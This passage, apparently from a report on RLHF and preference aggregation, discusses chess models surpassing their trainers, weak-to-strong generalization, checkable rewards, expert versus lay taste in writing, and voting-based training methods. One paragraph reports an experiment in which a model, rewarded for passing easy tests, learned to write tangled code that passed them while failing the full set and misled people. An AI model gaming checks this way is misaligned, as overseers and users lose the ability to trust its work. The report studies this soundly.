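Chess offers a cleaner test of whether a model can exceed the people it learns from, because games have winners and players have ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of human games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games between players rated up to 1000, and two others on games with limits of 1300 and 1500. The models learned to predict the next move from the text of the game, without being given the rules or any indication of which moves were good.

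Zhang and colleagues then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most likely output. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as the players in its data did. They prove that under idealized conditions such a model can't outperform the best of those players, because its expected result is the average of theirs. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays the most common move, which amounts to a vote among the players. At 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500.

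The improvement came mainly from avoiding blunders in a few important positions. In the 1000-limit model's games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, rose from 23% to 30%. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then make one terrible move, but other weak players usually make their mistakes in different positions.

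The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of its training games and suggest this is why. In their theory, a model can surpass its teachers only if the teachers' errors differ, either because each errs at random or because they are good at different things. If all the players misunderstand the same kind of endgame, the most common move there will be a bad one. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their method removes errors and gives no evidence that a model can find ideas that a human expert could not.

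These models learned to imitate games without any raters, but tuning against a reward model works similarly. When the base model is equally likely to give either response, raising β has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

A model trained on a weaker model's labels can also become more accurate than the weaker model, because it starts with more knowledge. Zhang and colleagues see this effect, called weak-to-strong generalization, as part of the same broad pattern. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in 2023, using small models as stand-ins for human raters who supervise a model more capable than themselves. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. With a training method that let GPT-4's answers differ from the labels when its confidence was high, its accuracy on standard language tasks came close to that of GPT-3.5.

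The results were much worse when the task was to predict which chatbot responses people prefer, with the stronger models typically recovering only about a tenth of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on accurate labels. Reward models perform this same task in RLHF, so the success on other tasks may not carry over. A strong model can also learn to predict its teacher's mistakes and then repeat them.

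### When every comparison is correct

Even when raters agree with each other and never make a mistake, training on their preferences can produce a poor model. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats problems as the voters and a model's problem-solving strategies as the candidates. The model can't always tell in advance which strategy suits a problem, so it has to use the same one for many problems.

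Suppose a model has three strategies for solving three math problems that it can't tell apart. The direct strategy answers the first two perfectly and fails on the third. The careful strategy checks its work and solves all three, but loses a little on each for being long-winded. The specialized strategy works only on the third. This example follows the pattern of one by Zhao and colleagues.

| Strategy | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Average quality | Borda count |
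|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 3 |
| Specialized | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 2 |

The careful strategy is best on average but never best on any one problem. Standard training picks the direct strategy, which has the highest Borda count. Training on majority labels would give the same result, since the direct strategy beats each of the others on two problems out of three. As with the Pell Grant, many small losses outweigh one large gain, but here all the raters agree. The comparisons record which answer is better, but not that failing a problem is far worse than solving it slowly.

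Zhao and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited, error-free data, any base model and any training method that uses only comparisons will fall short on some goal. On that goal, the tuned model is worse than the best achievable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how much quality ordinary training loses.

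Raters' random mistakes can help, because they reveal something about the size of the difference in quality between two answers, but only if the company knows how error rates depend on quality. Even then, some relationships between quality and error rates hide the size of the difference. If the chance of choosing an answer is its quality divided by the total quality of the two answers, raters split two to one whether the answers are worth 1 and 0.5 or 0.02 and 0.01. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst case under this rule grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

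To look for the problem in practice, they also collected two correct model answers to each of 50 math and reasoning questions, one of which backtracked to reconsider earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the rater, chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, with both detailed and minimal instructions. Yet backtracking is one of the ways reasoning models catch their errors. Human raters might be more tolerant of backtracking, but they could easily favor clean solutions too.

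Telling raters to call two answers a tie unless one is much better would let the careful strategy in the example above tie with the direct one on two problems and beat it on the third. This instruction works only when quality comes in a few broad grades. A more general remedy is to collect some numerical scores alongside the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the worst-case loss below a fixed factor using relatively few scores. The number it needs is proportional to the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

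### Answers that a program can check

When a program checks the result, as it can for much of mathematics and code, a typical rater's skill doesn't limit the model. The program gives a correct answer full credit even if most people would have rejected it.

A recent proof in mathematics is an extreme example of an answer that people could not have judged by reading. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

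The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check that compiled all 175,187 files and found no errors. People still had to judge whether the formal statement in Lean means the same thing as the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is short enough to read, and experts had already vetted it.

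A poll of mathematicians who had each skimmed part of the proof would have added almost nothing to these checks. The checks don't measure other qualities, however, and Torres points out that they establish the result without explaining it. Human skill also mattered in finding the proof, since Alpöge guided Claude through months of work.

A checkable reward improves accuracy only to the extent that the check measures correctness. In a programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, chosen to imitate how people evaluate code. The model learned to write tangled programs that passed the simple tests people tried but failed the full set. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. Chandna and colleagues found that the training had also cut off about a third of the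 programming problems partway through, which may have exaggerated the contrast.

Research on AI safety includes both kinds of task. In one set of experiments by Anthropic, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in language models, such as deception. Their best method for reducing deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The agents could measure whether an idea worked, but there is no comparable test for which of two untried research proposals is more worthwhile.

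*TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark for such judgments. It is unrelated to the image rankings of the same name. Experienced safety researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals with clear differences in score. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

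Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed only about 53% of the time. Afterward, agreement was 68% among preferences they held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared each person with researchers from a different discussion, so the rise doesn't simply reflect partners persuading each other. Some of the original disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and a conversation can correct a misreading without pooling.

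By Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote can be fairly accurate even when the agreement rate is only 53%. If every comparison had a right answer and all the researchers had the same independent chance of finding it, that rate could mean that each was right about 62% of the time. A majority of 11 would then be right about 80% of the time. But the researchers would agree just as often if each were wrong about 62% of the time, and the majority would then be wrong about 80% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires some evidence of which proposals turned out well.

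## Does lay raters' taste hold down the quality of writing?

Pooling can cancel raters' random mistakes, but it can't change what they like. If most raters enjoy a smooth, easy story and trained writers prefer a stranger one, hiring more raters only measures the majority's taste more precisely. This is the best argument that pooling limits the quality of writing. Experiments confirm that trained writers and lay readers often disagree about prose, but they don't show that lay raters' taste limited the models' writing.

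### Ninety lay raters and ten experts

Suppose 90 lay raters and 10 experts compare two stories. One is clear and touching, and the other is harder to follow but more original. 70% of the lay raters prefer the clear story, while 90% of the experts prefer the original one. The clear story gets 64 votes, 63 from lay raters and 1 from an expert, and the original story gets 36. The table shows the best-fitting rewards for this pair, with their average set to zero.

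| Raters | Votes for the original story | Reward, clear story | Reward, original story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 lay raters, 10 experts | 36% | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| 900 lay raters, 100 experts | 36% | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| Experts only | 90% | −1.10 | 1.10 |

Using ten times as many raters does not change the rewards. By the experts' standard, each lay rater chooses correctly only 30% of the time, so by Condorcet's theorem, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. The original story would get the higher reward only if experts made up more than a third of the pool.

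Lay taste holds down quality only when the two groups want opposite things. A third story that was both clear and original might please everyone, and it would then get the highest pooled score. The harm from lay taste therefore depends on how often the groups conflict and whether any candidate satisfies both.

### Trained writers and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with 28 writers, mostly from leading US Master of Fine Arts programs in creative writing. Writers and models produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Both got the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what the excerpt should contain. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and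 Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

The researchers then trained 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete books of one living author. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt, converted from the paper's odds ratios.

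| Question and readers | Prompted models | Models trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing, trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| Better writing, general readers | 57% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| Closer to the author's style, general readers | 51% | 80% |

Before the extra training, general readers tended to prefer the AI excerpt on quality, while trained writers tended to prefer the other one, as in the two-story example. A pool with one trained writer for every nine general readers would have chosen the AI excerpt about 54% of the time. Trained writers would have needed to make up about a quarter of the pool to reverse the result.

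*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analyzes how the same 28 writers and 131 lay judges explained their choices. The lay judges tended to praise excerpts that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. The writers discussed the narrator's perspective, the imagery and whether a passage explained too much.

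Some of the gap could come from the writers' closer reading rather than their taste. The writers earned $75 for every ten comparisons of quality, while general readers in the larger study earned about $15 an hour. The writers' explanations averaged 126 words, and the general readers' averaged 79. A company could get closer reading from lay raters by paying them more and giving them more time.

An earlier experiment found a similar lay taste in poetry. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, used poems that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in the style of poets such as Emily Dickinson and T.S. Eliot. When 1,634 people each read five real poems and five imitations, they were slightly less accurate than chance at telling them apart. Another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty and rhythm. Those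 who knew nothing about who wrote the poems rated the AI poems more favorably than the real ones. Those who believed that a poem came from AI rated it lower on 13 of the qualities, whether or not it did.

ChatGPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the experiment doesn't show how well AI writes poetry now, but the readers' reaction is still informative. Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts found the AI poems easier to understand and mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence.

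*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) compared 101 readers across five existing datasets. Business students preferred AI-written film synopses to human ones 58% of the time, while critics and professional writers preferred AI stories to stories from *The New Yorker* only 2% of the time. Taste alone doesn't explain this gap, because the groups read different texts and the students' human-written synopses were by average writers. The paper also modeled each reader's choices using features of the texts. A cluster of mostly lay readers gave more weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, while a cluster of mostly experts gave more weight to themes, rhetorical variety and changes in emotion.

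### Did lay taste limit the models?

After further training on one author's books, at a median cost of $81 per author, GPT-4o wrote prose that trained writers preferred. This suggests that its earlier training, rather than its ability, had limited its writing, at least for short excerpts with detailed instructions. But it doesn't show that pooled raters caused the limit. The new training used books instead of raters' comparisons, and it narrowed each copy of the model to one author's style. GPT-4o's usual style could have come from the example answers it was trained on, its developer's guidelines or the responses raters chose between.

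The share of general readers' choices that went to AI rose from 57% to 70% after the model was moved toward the experts' taste, which counts against a simple version of the ceiling argument. If earlier training had sacrificed the experts' taste to give lay readers what they liked best, this change should have made the model less popular with lay readers. The size of the increase is uncertain because the two figures cover different sets of authors and the first also includes two other companies' models. Still, the trained copies did better with both groups, like the third story that was both clear and original. Perhaps GPT-4o's raters had rarely seen such prose among the candidates they rated.

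Lay raters may have held down the quality of writing through indifference. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted models' excerpts but only 3% of those from the copies trained on books. Trained writers tended to reject the flagged excerpts, partly because of clichés, while general readers did not mark them down. A pool mostly of general readers would therefore do little to steer a model away from clichés. But if lay raters have no preference either way, a few experts can decide which response scores higher, as they can with errors that most raters miss.

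### Training on expert judgments

A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same pairs of responses, one with experts' labels and the other with lay raters' labels. No published study appears to have done this for writing. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) came fairly close. It trained a reward model on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs and expert writers' edits of them, treating each edited version as better than the original.

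On four test sets, this reward model picked the text that experts preferred between 67% and nearly 100% of the time. On crowd votes from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), it matched the voters' choice only 51% of the time. A general-purpose reward model did slightly better on the crowd votes, at 56%, but agreed with the experts on only 34% of pairs in a set where people had written both passages.

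These results are consistent with a conflict between expert and popular taste, but they have other possible explanations. None of the models compared matched more than 60% of the crowd votes, so the votes may be noisy or hard to predict. Every training pair compared an AI draft with a version that a person had improved, so the reward model may have partly learned to recognize AI-sounding text. Its score of 51% also means its preferences were almost unrelated to the crowd's, not opposed to them.

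The expert-trained reward model improved writing by expert standards. For each of 100 drafts, the researchers generated 20 edited versions and used the reward model to pick the best. Nine professional writers then ranked the results from 1 (best) to 3. The chosen edits had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for randomly chosen edits and 2.26 for the original drafts. Lay readers did not take part, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement made the writing less popular.

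Ordinary reward models seem to have learned little about literary taste of any kind. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts that were similar in length and free of grammatical and factual errors. The models matched trained annotators' preferences 52.7% of the time, compared with 95% on a benchmark about safety, facts and following instructions. If they had learned a taste opposed to the annotators', they should have scored well below 50%.

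Outside literary writing, experts and lay raters may differ less. In *Whose Gold?*, the annotators were crowdworkers and experts who judged chatbot responses for a dataset called MultiPref. The experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). When both crowdworkers agreed on a pair of responses and both experts also agreed, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The rate across all pairs is probably higher, because pairs on which people agree tend to be easier. *VisJudge-Bench* (2025) found only limited differences between professionals' and other people's ratings of charts and other data visualizations.

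Replacing lay raters with AI judges might not bring the labels closer to expert opinion. The three AI judges in *Whose Gold?* agreed with the crowd 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. Some training sets also leave out contested cases. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a story reward model whose developers had several AI models vote on each pair of stories and kept only pairs with high agreement. This step could easily remove stories on which experts and lay readers disagree.

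A rubric written by experts would also miss some of what they respond to. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that learn directly from texts and preferences with models that rely on explicit criteria. In creative writing, humor and peer review, explicit criteria captured 61% to 85% of the preferences that the models learning directly could predict. The criteria captured more of experts' selections than of community votes, so popular taste may be even harder to write down.

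MultiPref already contains labels from both lay raters and experts for the same responses, so researchers could use it to run the direct test and have both groups judge the results. A similar dataset of stories would test taste better, because the experts in MultiPref are subject specialists rather than trained writers.

### Whose standard counts as quality?

So far, "quality" has mostly meant what trained writers prefer. But a company could reasonably tune its chatbot to please its users. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon note that their general readers resemble the book-buying public more closely than the trained writers do. In the two-story example, a model tuned only on experts' choices would give 70% of lay users the story they like less, which would lower quality as measured by users' preferences.

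Marco and colleagues argue that a universal standard for good writing may be too simple. Researchers sometimes use a popular standard for convenience. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) measures success with a model trained on votes for Reddit stories, but does not treat this as proof of better writing in general. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) rejects the popular verdict on Porter and Machery's AI poems.

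Experts also disagree with each other. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In judging quality, the trained writers' kappa was 0.41 for the prompted models' excerpts and 0.67 for those from the copies trained on books. The general readers' figures were 0.08 and 0.12. The writers therefore agreed moderately about quality, while the general readers agreed very little. In MultiPref, where raters could also call a tie, the two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of pairs.

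Agreement can also look higher than it is. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers which phrases in a passage were original, and reported a kappa of 0.78. They set chance agreement at 50% when calculating kappa, so two writers agreed about 89% of the time. But the writers called only 7% of phrases original, so they would have agreed about 87% of the time even if they had marked phrases at random at that rate.

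When experts do agree, it may be because they had a similar education. The 28 writers all lived in the United States, and nearly all had trained in similar programs. They also didn't always apply the standards they valued. When one writer learned that they had preferred AI excerpts, they told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that they had been "looking primarily for just readability".

Some popular preferences may be mistakes by the reader's own standards. If a reader rejects a poem because it seems incoherent, but likes it better after a short explanation, the first choice was partly an error. An expert might have predicted the second choice better. If the reader understands the poem and still prefers a simpler one, the difference is a matter of taste. Researchers could ask lay readers to choose again after an explanation and count how many change their minds.

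How much weight experts should get also depends on why a company consults raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between treating raters as an extension of the designers, as evidence and as an authority. If raters stand in for the designers, a lay rater whose taste differs from the designers' is a poor substitute. If their choices are evidence about which response is better, experts should count for more wherever they judge more reliably. If raters have authority because the model will serve people like them, experts should count no more than anyone else. The paper places Anthropic's 2022 research on RLHF in the evidence category, partly because the company did little to filter its raters and hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd".

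## Can other ways of aggregating avoid the pull to the middle?

Researchers have proposed several ways to combine raters' preferences without settling on a compromise. Some choose a different response but still give it to every user, so somebody is still disappointed. Others give a mix of responses, or different responses to different users. These can avoid the middle, but most of them need more information from raters, and they create new problems.

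Suppose 60% of raters want a terse answer, at 0 on a scale of length, and 40% want a detailed one, at 10. Every rater prefers whichever of two responses is closer to the length they want. The table shows what each method would produce if the company set no penalty for drifting from the base model.

| Method | What users get | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | One response | 0 if candidates vary only in length, 4 if they fill a plane evenly |
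| Majority labels or the sign estimator | One response | 0 |
| Nash learning | One response | 0 |
| Maximin training | One response | 5 |
| Proportional veto core | One response | 4 if candidates are spread evenly from 0 to 10 |
| Population-proportional alignment | A mix | 0 for 60% of responses and 10 for 40%, if these are the only candidates |
| Calibrated ensemble, sampled at random | A mix | 0 for 60% of responses and 10 for 40% |
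| Personal reward models | Different responses | 0 or 10, depending on the user |

A compromise is sometimes the right choice. A length of 4 gives the highest average satisfaction if people's dislike of a response grows with the square of its distance from what they want.

### The cost in average satisfaction

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average satisfaction a training method can lose. They assume each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the best average utility any model could achieve divided by the tuned model's average utility, calculated for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 would mean that the tuned model achieves the best possible average for every population.

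Suppose the 60% who want a terse answer don't care very much, and get a utility of 0.4 from it and 0 from a detailed answer. The other 40% get 1 from a detailed answer and 0 from a terse one. Suppose also that raters are somewhat noisy, with k = 5 on the S-shaped choice curve, where a higher k means more reliable choices. The first group then picks the terse answer 88% of the time, and the second picks the detailed one more than 99% of the time. The terse answer wins 53% of comparisons, so standard training favors it, even though the detailed answer's average utility is 1.7 times as high (0.40 versus 0.24).

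Other populations can do worse. With no drift penalty, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of standard training is at least about k when k is large, and at most about k²/4. Alipour and Goyal's guarantee for the Borda winner lowers that upper limit to about k. For Nash learning, which tunes a model to hold its own against any rival in pairwise comparisons, the distortion is

(k/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ)

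or roughly k/2. When k is 5, the limit is 2.5 for Nash learning and 5.1 for standard training.

If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee less distortion than Nash learning, because choices understate strong preferences. If the terse group's utility were 0.32 instead of 0.4, the votes would split almost evenly, as they would if nobody had a preference, yet the detailed answer would have twice the average utility. A method that uses only the votes can't distinguish these two situations.

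With two responses, Nash learning also follows the majority, so it gives the terse answer too. Its better guarantee comes from cases with more responses, but it has a weakness there as well. Exact copies of a response don't affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that near-copies can, however close they are to the original.

### When the compared responses don't match the model's own

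The loss can be far larger when a penalty keeps the tuned model close to the base model. The following example has the same structure as one in Gölz and colleagues' proof.

Suppose a base model gives a plain answer half the time and a playful one half the time, and almost never gives an expert answer. Nearly all of the company's comparisons involve the expert answer, perhaps because it came from a stronger model. For 97% of raters, the expert answer is worth 1, the plain one 0.2 and the playful one 0. For the other 3%, the playful answer is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0.

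With k = 5, the plain answer beats the expert one 3.2% of the time, and the playful answer beats it 3.6% of the time. If the expert answer is 150 times as common in the candidate pool as each of the others, these win rates determine the scores, so the playful answer scores higher than the plain one. The penalty stops the tuned model from giving the expert answer often, so tuning moves the model toward the playful answer. Yet 71% of raters would choose the plain answer over the playful one, and its average utility is more than six times as high.

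The loss in examples like this grows exponentially with k and can reach a factor of about 600 when k is 10. If the company doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently, no limit based on k exists. Nash learning's guarantee of roughly k/2 still holds in all these cases, because the tuned model competes only with other models that stay equally close to the base model. Those models mostly give plain or playful answers, so the direct comparison between plain and playful answers decides the result.

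Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), reply that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the candidate pool and the base model's own responses, rather than from standard training in general. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The new analysis covers a version of RLHF that clips rewards to a fixed range. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to k × B, where B is an upper limit on the mismatch. B is a logarithm, so it rises slowly. The log ratio is 4.6 for a response that is 100 times as common in one distribution as in the other, and 9.2 for one that is 10,000 times as common.

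When the two distributions match, distortion is proportional to k, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* says in its lay summary that RLHF can then produce a model "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". This claim is stronger than the theorem supports, because the theorem still allows a loss that grows with k.

The two results are compatible and give a company two ways to avoid the worst losses. It can switch to Nash learning, or it can keep standard training and collect comparisons of responses from the model it is about to tune. Reusing comparisons of other models' responses is cheaper but increases the mismatch. These are all worst-case results, so they don't show how much satisfaction ordinary training loses.

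### Losses that follow the majority

A company can also keep its reward model and change the loss function. Let Δ be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The standard loss keeps growing as the scores contradict a rater's choice more strongly. An and colleagues replace it with

1 / (1 + exp(Δ/τ))

where τ is a small positive number. This loss is close to 0 when the scores agree with a rater's choice and close to 1 when they don't. Minimizing it therefore comes down to finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices, which is the Kemeny rule. Their loss for the Copeland rule also levels off once the scores clearly favor one response, and adds a small penalty to stop the gaps between scores from growing forever.

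In simulated votes over five to nine options, standard training often missed the Condorcet winner when raters fell into groups with different tastes. The Kemeny loss always ranked the Condorcet winner first. The Copeland loss did so when the winner's majorities were stable, but it was unstable near a tie because a few votes could change the winner. The proof for the Copeland loss covers only one pair at a time, so the evidence that this loss reproduces the Copeland rule for many responses comes mainly from these simulations. The experiments gave each option its own score and involved no language model.

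Aouad and colleagues started from a different goal and reached almost the same loss as An and colleagues' Kemeny loss. Their sign estimator is meant to find the response with the highest average utility, not to follow a voting rule. It fits scores that agree with as many recorded choices as possible. That loss is hard to minimize because it jumps between two values, so in practice they smooth it. The smoothed version differs from the Kemeny loss only by a constant and a change of scale.

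The sign estimator assumes that preferences are symmetric around their average, so that the answer most raters prefer also has the higher average utility. This assumption fails in the 60/40 population when the smaller group cares more. The estimator then selects the terse answer, which wins 53% of comparisons but has the lower average utility.

Aouad and colleagues also tried the sign estimator on their 200 simulated raters, which they had based on real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o mini estimated how likely each simulated rater was to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers then drew labels from these probabilities and fitted reward models to them. The sign estimator cut the share of pairs ranked incorrectly from about 12% under standard training to less than 8%. The method assumes symmetric preferences,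 and these weren't exactly symmetric, so it can tolerate some departure from that assumption. The simulated raters differed fairly little, by about 10 percentage points on a typical pair. When the researchers exaggerated the differences, the sign estimator's advantage grew.

The new loss works without information about who made each choice, but it may require more data. Aouad and colleagues prove that its error shrinks at least as fast as one over the cube root of the number of comparisons. At that rate, halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many for a typical statistical estimate.

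### The worst-off group and common ground

Maximin training optimizes the model for the group it serves worst. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and tunes the language model to raise the lowest group's average reward. If both groups in the 60/40 population lose satisfaction at the same rate as a response moves away from the length they want, the result is a length of 5, which is closer to the middle than anything standard training would choose for them. The result would still be 5 if only 1% of raters wanted detail, because group size doesn't affect it.

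The company has to choose the number of groups, and that choice matters a great deal. The sorting step starts with a guess at the groups, fits a reward model to each, moves raters to the group whose model best predicts their choices, and repeats. Aouad and colleagues tested whether this step could recover the population's average preference, using five comparisons from each of their simulated raters. Two groups did better than standard training, but results got worse with three or five, possibly because each group had too little data. They didn't test the maximin step. Sorting also requires several comparisons from each rater and a record of who made them.

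Sometimes the middle is the goal, as when a group drafting a joint statement wants something that most of its members can accept. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes AI systems, such as the Habermas machine, that help groups find such a statement. One standard for choosing it is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981. Under this standard, 40% of the people should be able to veto up to 40% of the candidate statements. A group can block a statement if all its members prefer every alternative in some set to that statement, and the group's share of the people plus the set's share of the candidates exceeds 100%. The core consists of the statements that no group can block, and there is always at least one.

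Suppose the candidate statements are spread evenly in length from 0 to 10. The 60% of raters who want a terse statement prefer everything shorter than 5, which is half the candidates, to a statement of length 5. They can block that statement because 60% plus 50% is more than 100%. In the same way, they can block any length above 4. The other 40%, who want a longer one, can block any length below 4 because more than 60% of the candidates are longer, so only 4 remains. If the split were 90 to 10, the same reasoning would give a length of 1.

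The outcome shifts gradually as opinion changes, whereas under majority rule it would jump from 0 to 10 when the detailed group passed 50%. But the outcome depends on which statements are candidates, as it does with a Borda count. If the only options were 0 and 10, the core would contain just the terse statement. The method also requires people to rank many statements, or a model that can predict their rankings.

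### Mixing responses

A model could instead give the terse answer 60% of the time and the detailed one 40% of the time. Both groups would then sometimes get the kind of answer they want, but a random user would get it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, compared with 60% if the model is always terse. Mixing also works poorly for questions of fact. If 40% of raters prefer a wrong answer, a model that matches their proportions gives that answer 40% of the time.

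The case for mixing is stronger when the strength of people's preferences is unknown. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, study raters who judge responses by a weighted sum of d features and always report their rankings correctly. In the worst case, any method that picks a single response has distortion that grows at least as fast as d², while a well-designed lottery can limit the growth to √d.

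Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a way to produce a proportional mix from ordinary comparisons:

1. For each response, find its worst result, meaning its lowest share of the vote against any rival.
2. Treat that share as the largest possible fraction of raters who like the response best, since those raters would choose it every time.
3. Give each response a probability proportional to that share.

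With only the two answers, the worst results are 60% and 40%, so the mix matches the population. In the color example, the method gives blue 60% of the time and red 40%, matching the shares of people who rank them first. Green never appears because it gets no votes against red.

When a medium-length answer is added, it loses to the terse answer with 40% of the vote, so its worst result equals that of the detailed answer. The method then gives the terse answer 43% of the time and the other two 29% each, although nobody likes the medium one best. With 11 answers, at lengths from 0 to 10, the terse answer appears only 13% of the time and each of the others about 9%. Kim and colleagues prove that any method using only pairwise vote shares has a similar limit. With M answers, no such method can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share.

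They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. "Minimum share" in the table is a film's probability of being recommended divided by the fraction of people who ranked it first, for the film where this ratio is lowest.

| Method | Win rate against a random film | Minimum share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| Proportional method | 60% | 0.49 |

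Proportional mixing greatly lowers the win rate. A setting lets a company trade proportionality for a higher win rate, but Kim and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee some proportionality and also choose the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Proportional mixing also makes dishonest voting less useful, because a group with less than half the population can't push its favorite above 50% if the favorite's worst result is no more than 50%.

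They then tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, using GPT-4.1 to simulate raters who preferred different levels of expertise or different styles. On style, the minimum share was 0.50, compared with 0.38 for direct preference optimization, but the win rate was about one percentage point lower. On expertise, the differences were very small. GPT-4.1 also classified the responses, which makes the measurements noisy.

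*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards*, by Halpern and colleagues, produces a mix by training several reward models. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted fraction of reward models that score one response higher matches the fraction of raters who prefer it. For the 60/40 population, a reward model with a weight of 60% could score terse answers higher, and another with a weight of 40% could score detailed ones higher.

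The company trains the first reward model on the raters' vote shares, then trains the next on what the first got wrong. After each addition, it adjusts the weights to best fit the votes. The number of models needed depends on the accuracy the company wants, not on the number of raters. Halpern and colleagues built ensembles from Llama 3 8B on four datasets. Two to four models often matched the vote shares better than any single reward model that picks a winner for each pair, and the gains faded after about six.

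Meeting that standard shows little, because a single Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60/40 split. The advantage of an ensemble is that each member favors one style consistently, so tuning a separate language model on each member can produce one model that gives terse answers and another that gives detailed ones. A company could then choose between them at random, show users both answers, or let users pick a model. It could also merge the answers into one, but that would bring back the compromise.

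Ensembles need several judgments on each pair, which many companies don't pay for. Each member also requires training another reward model and another language model. Some members may reflect extreme views, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a company can remove them without losing much calibration.

### Why two comparisons reveal more than one

Kim and colleagues' method gives the medium answer too much weight because single comparisons don't show which response each rater likes best. Two very different populations can produce the same votes.

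| Ranking, best to worst | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Terse, medium, detailed | 60% | 20% |
| Detailed, medium, terse | 40% | 0% |
| Medium, detailed, terse | 0% | 40% |
| Terse, detailed, medium | 0% | 40% |

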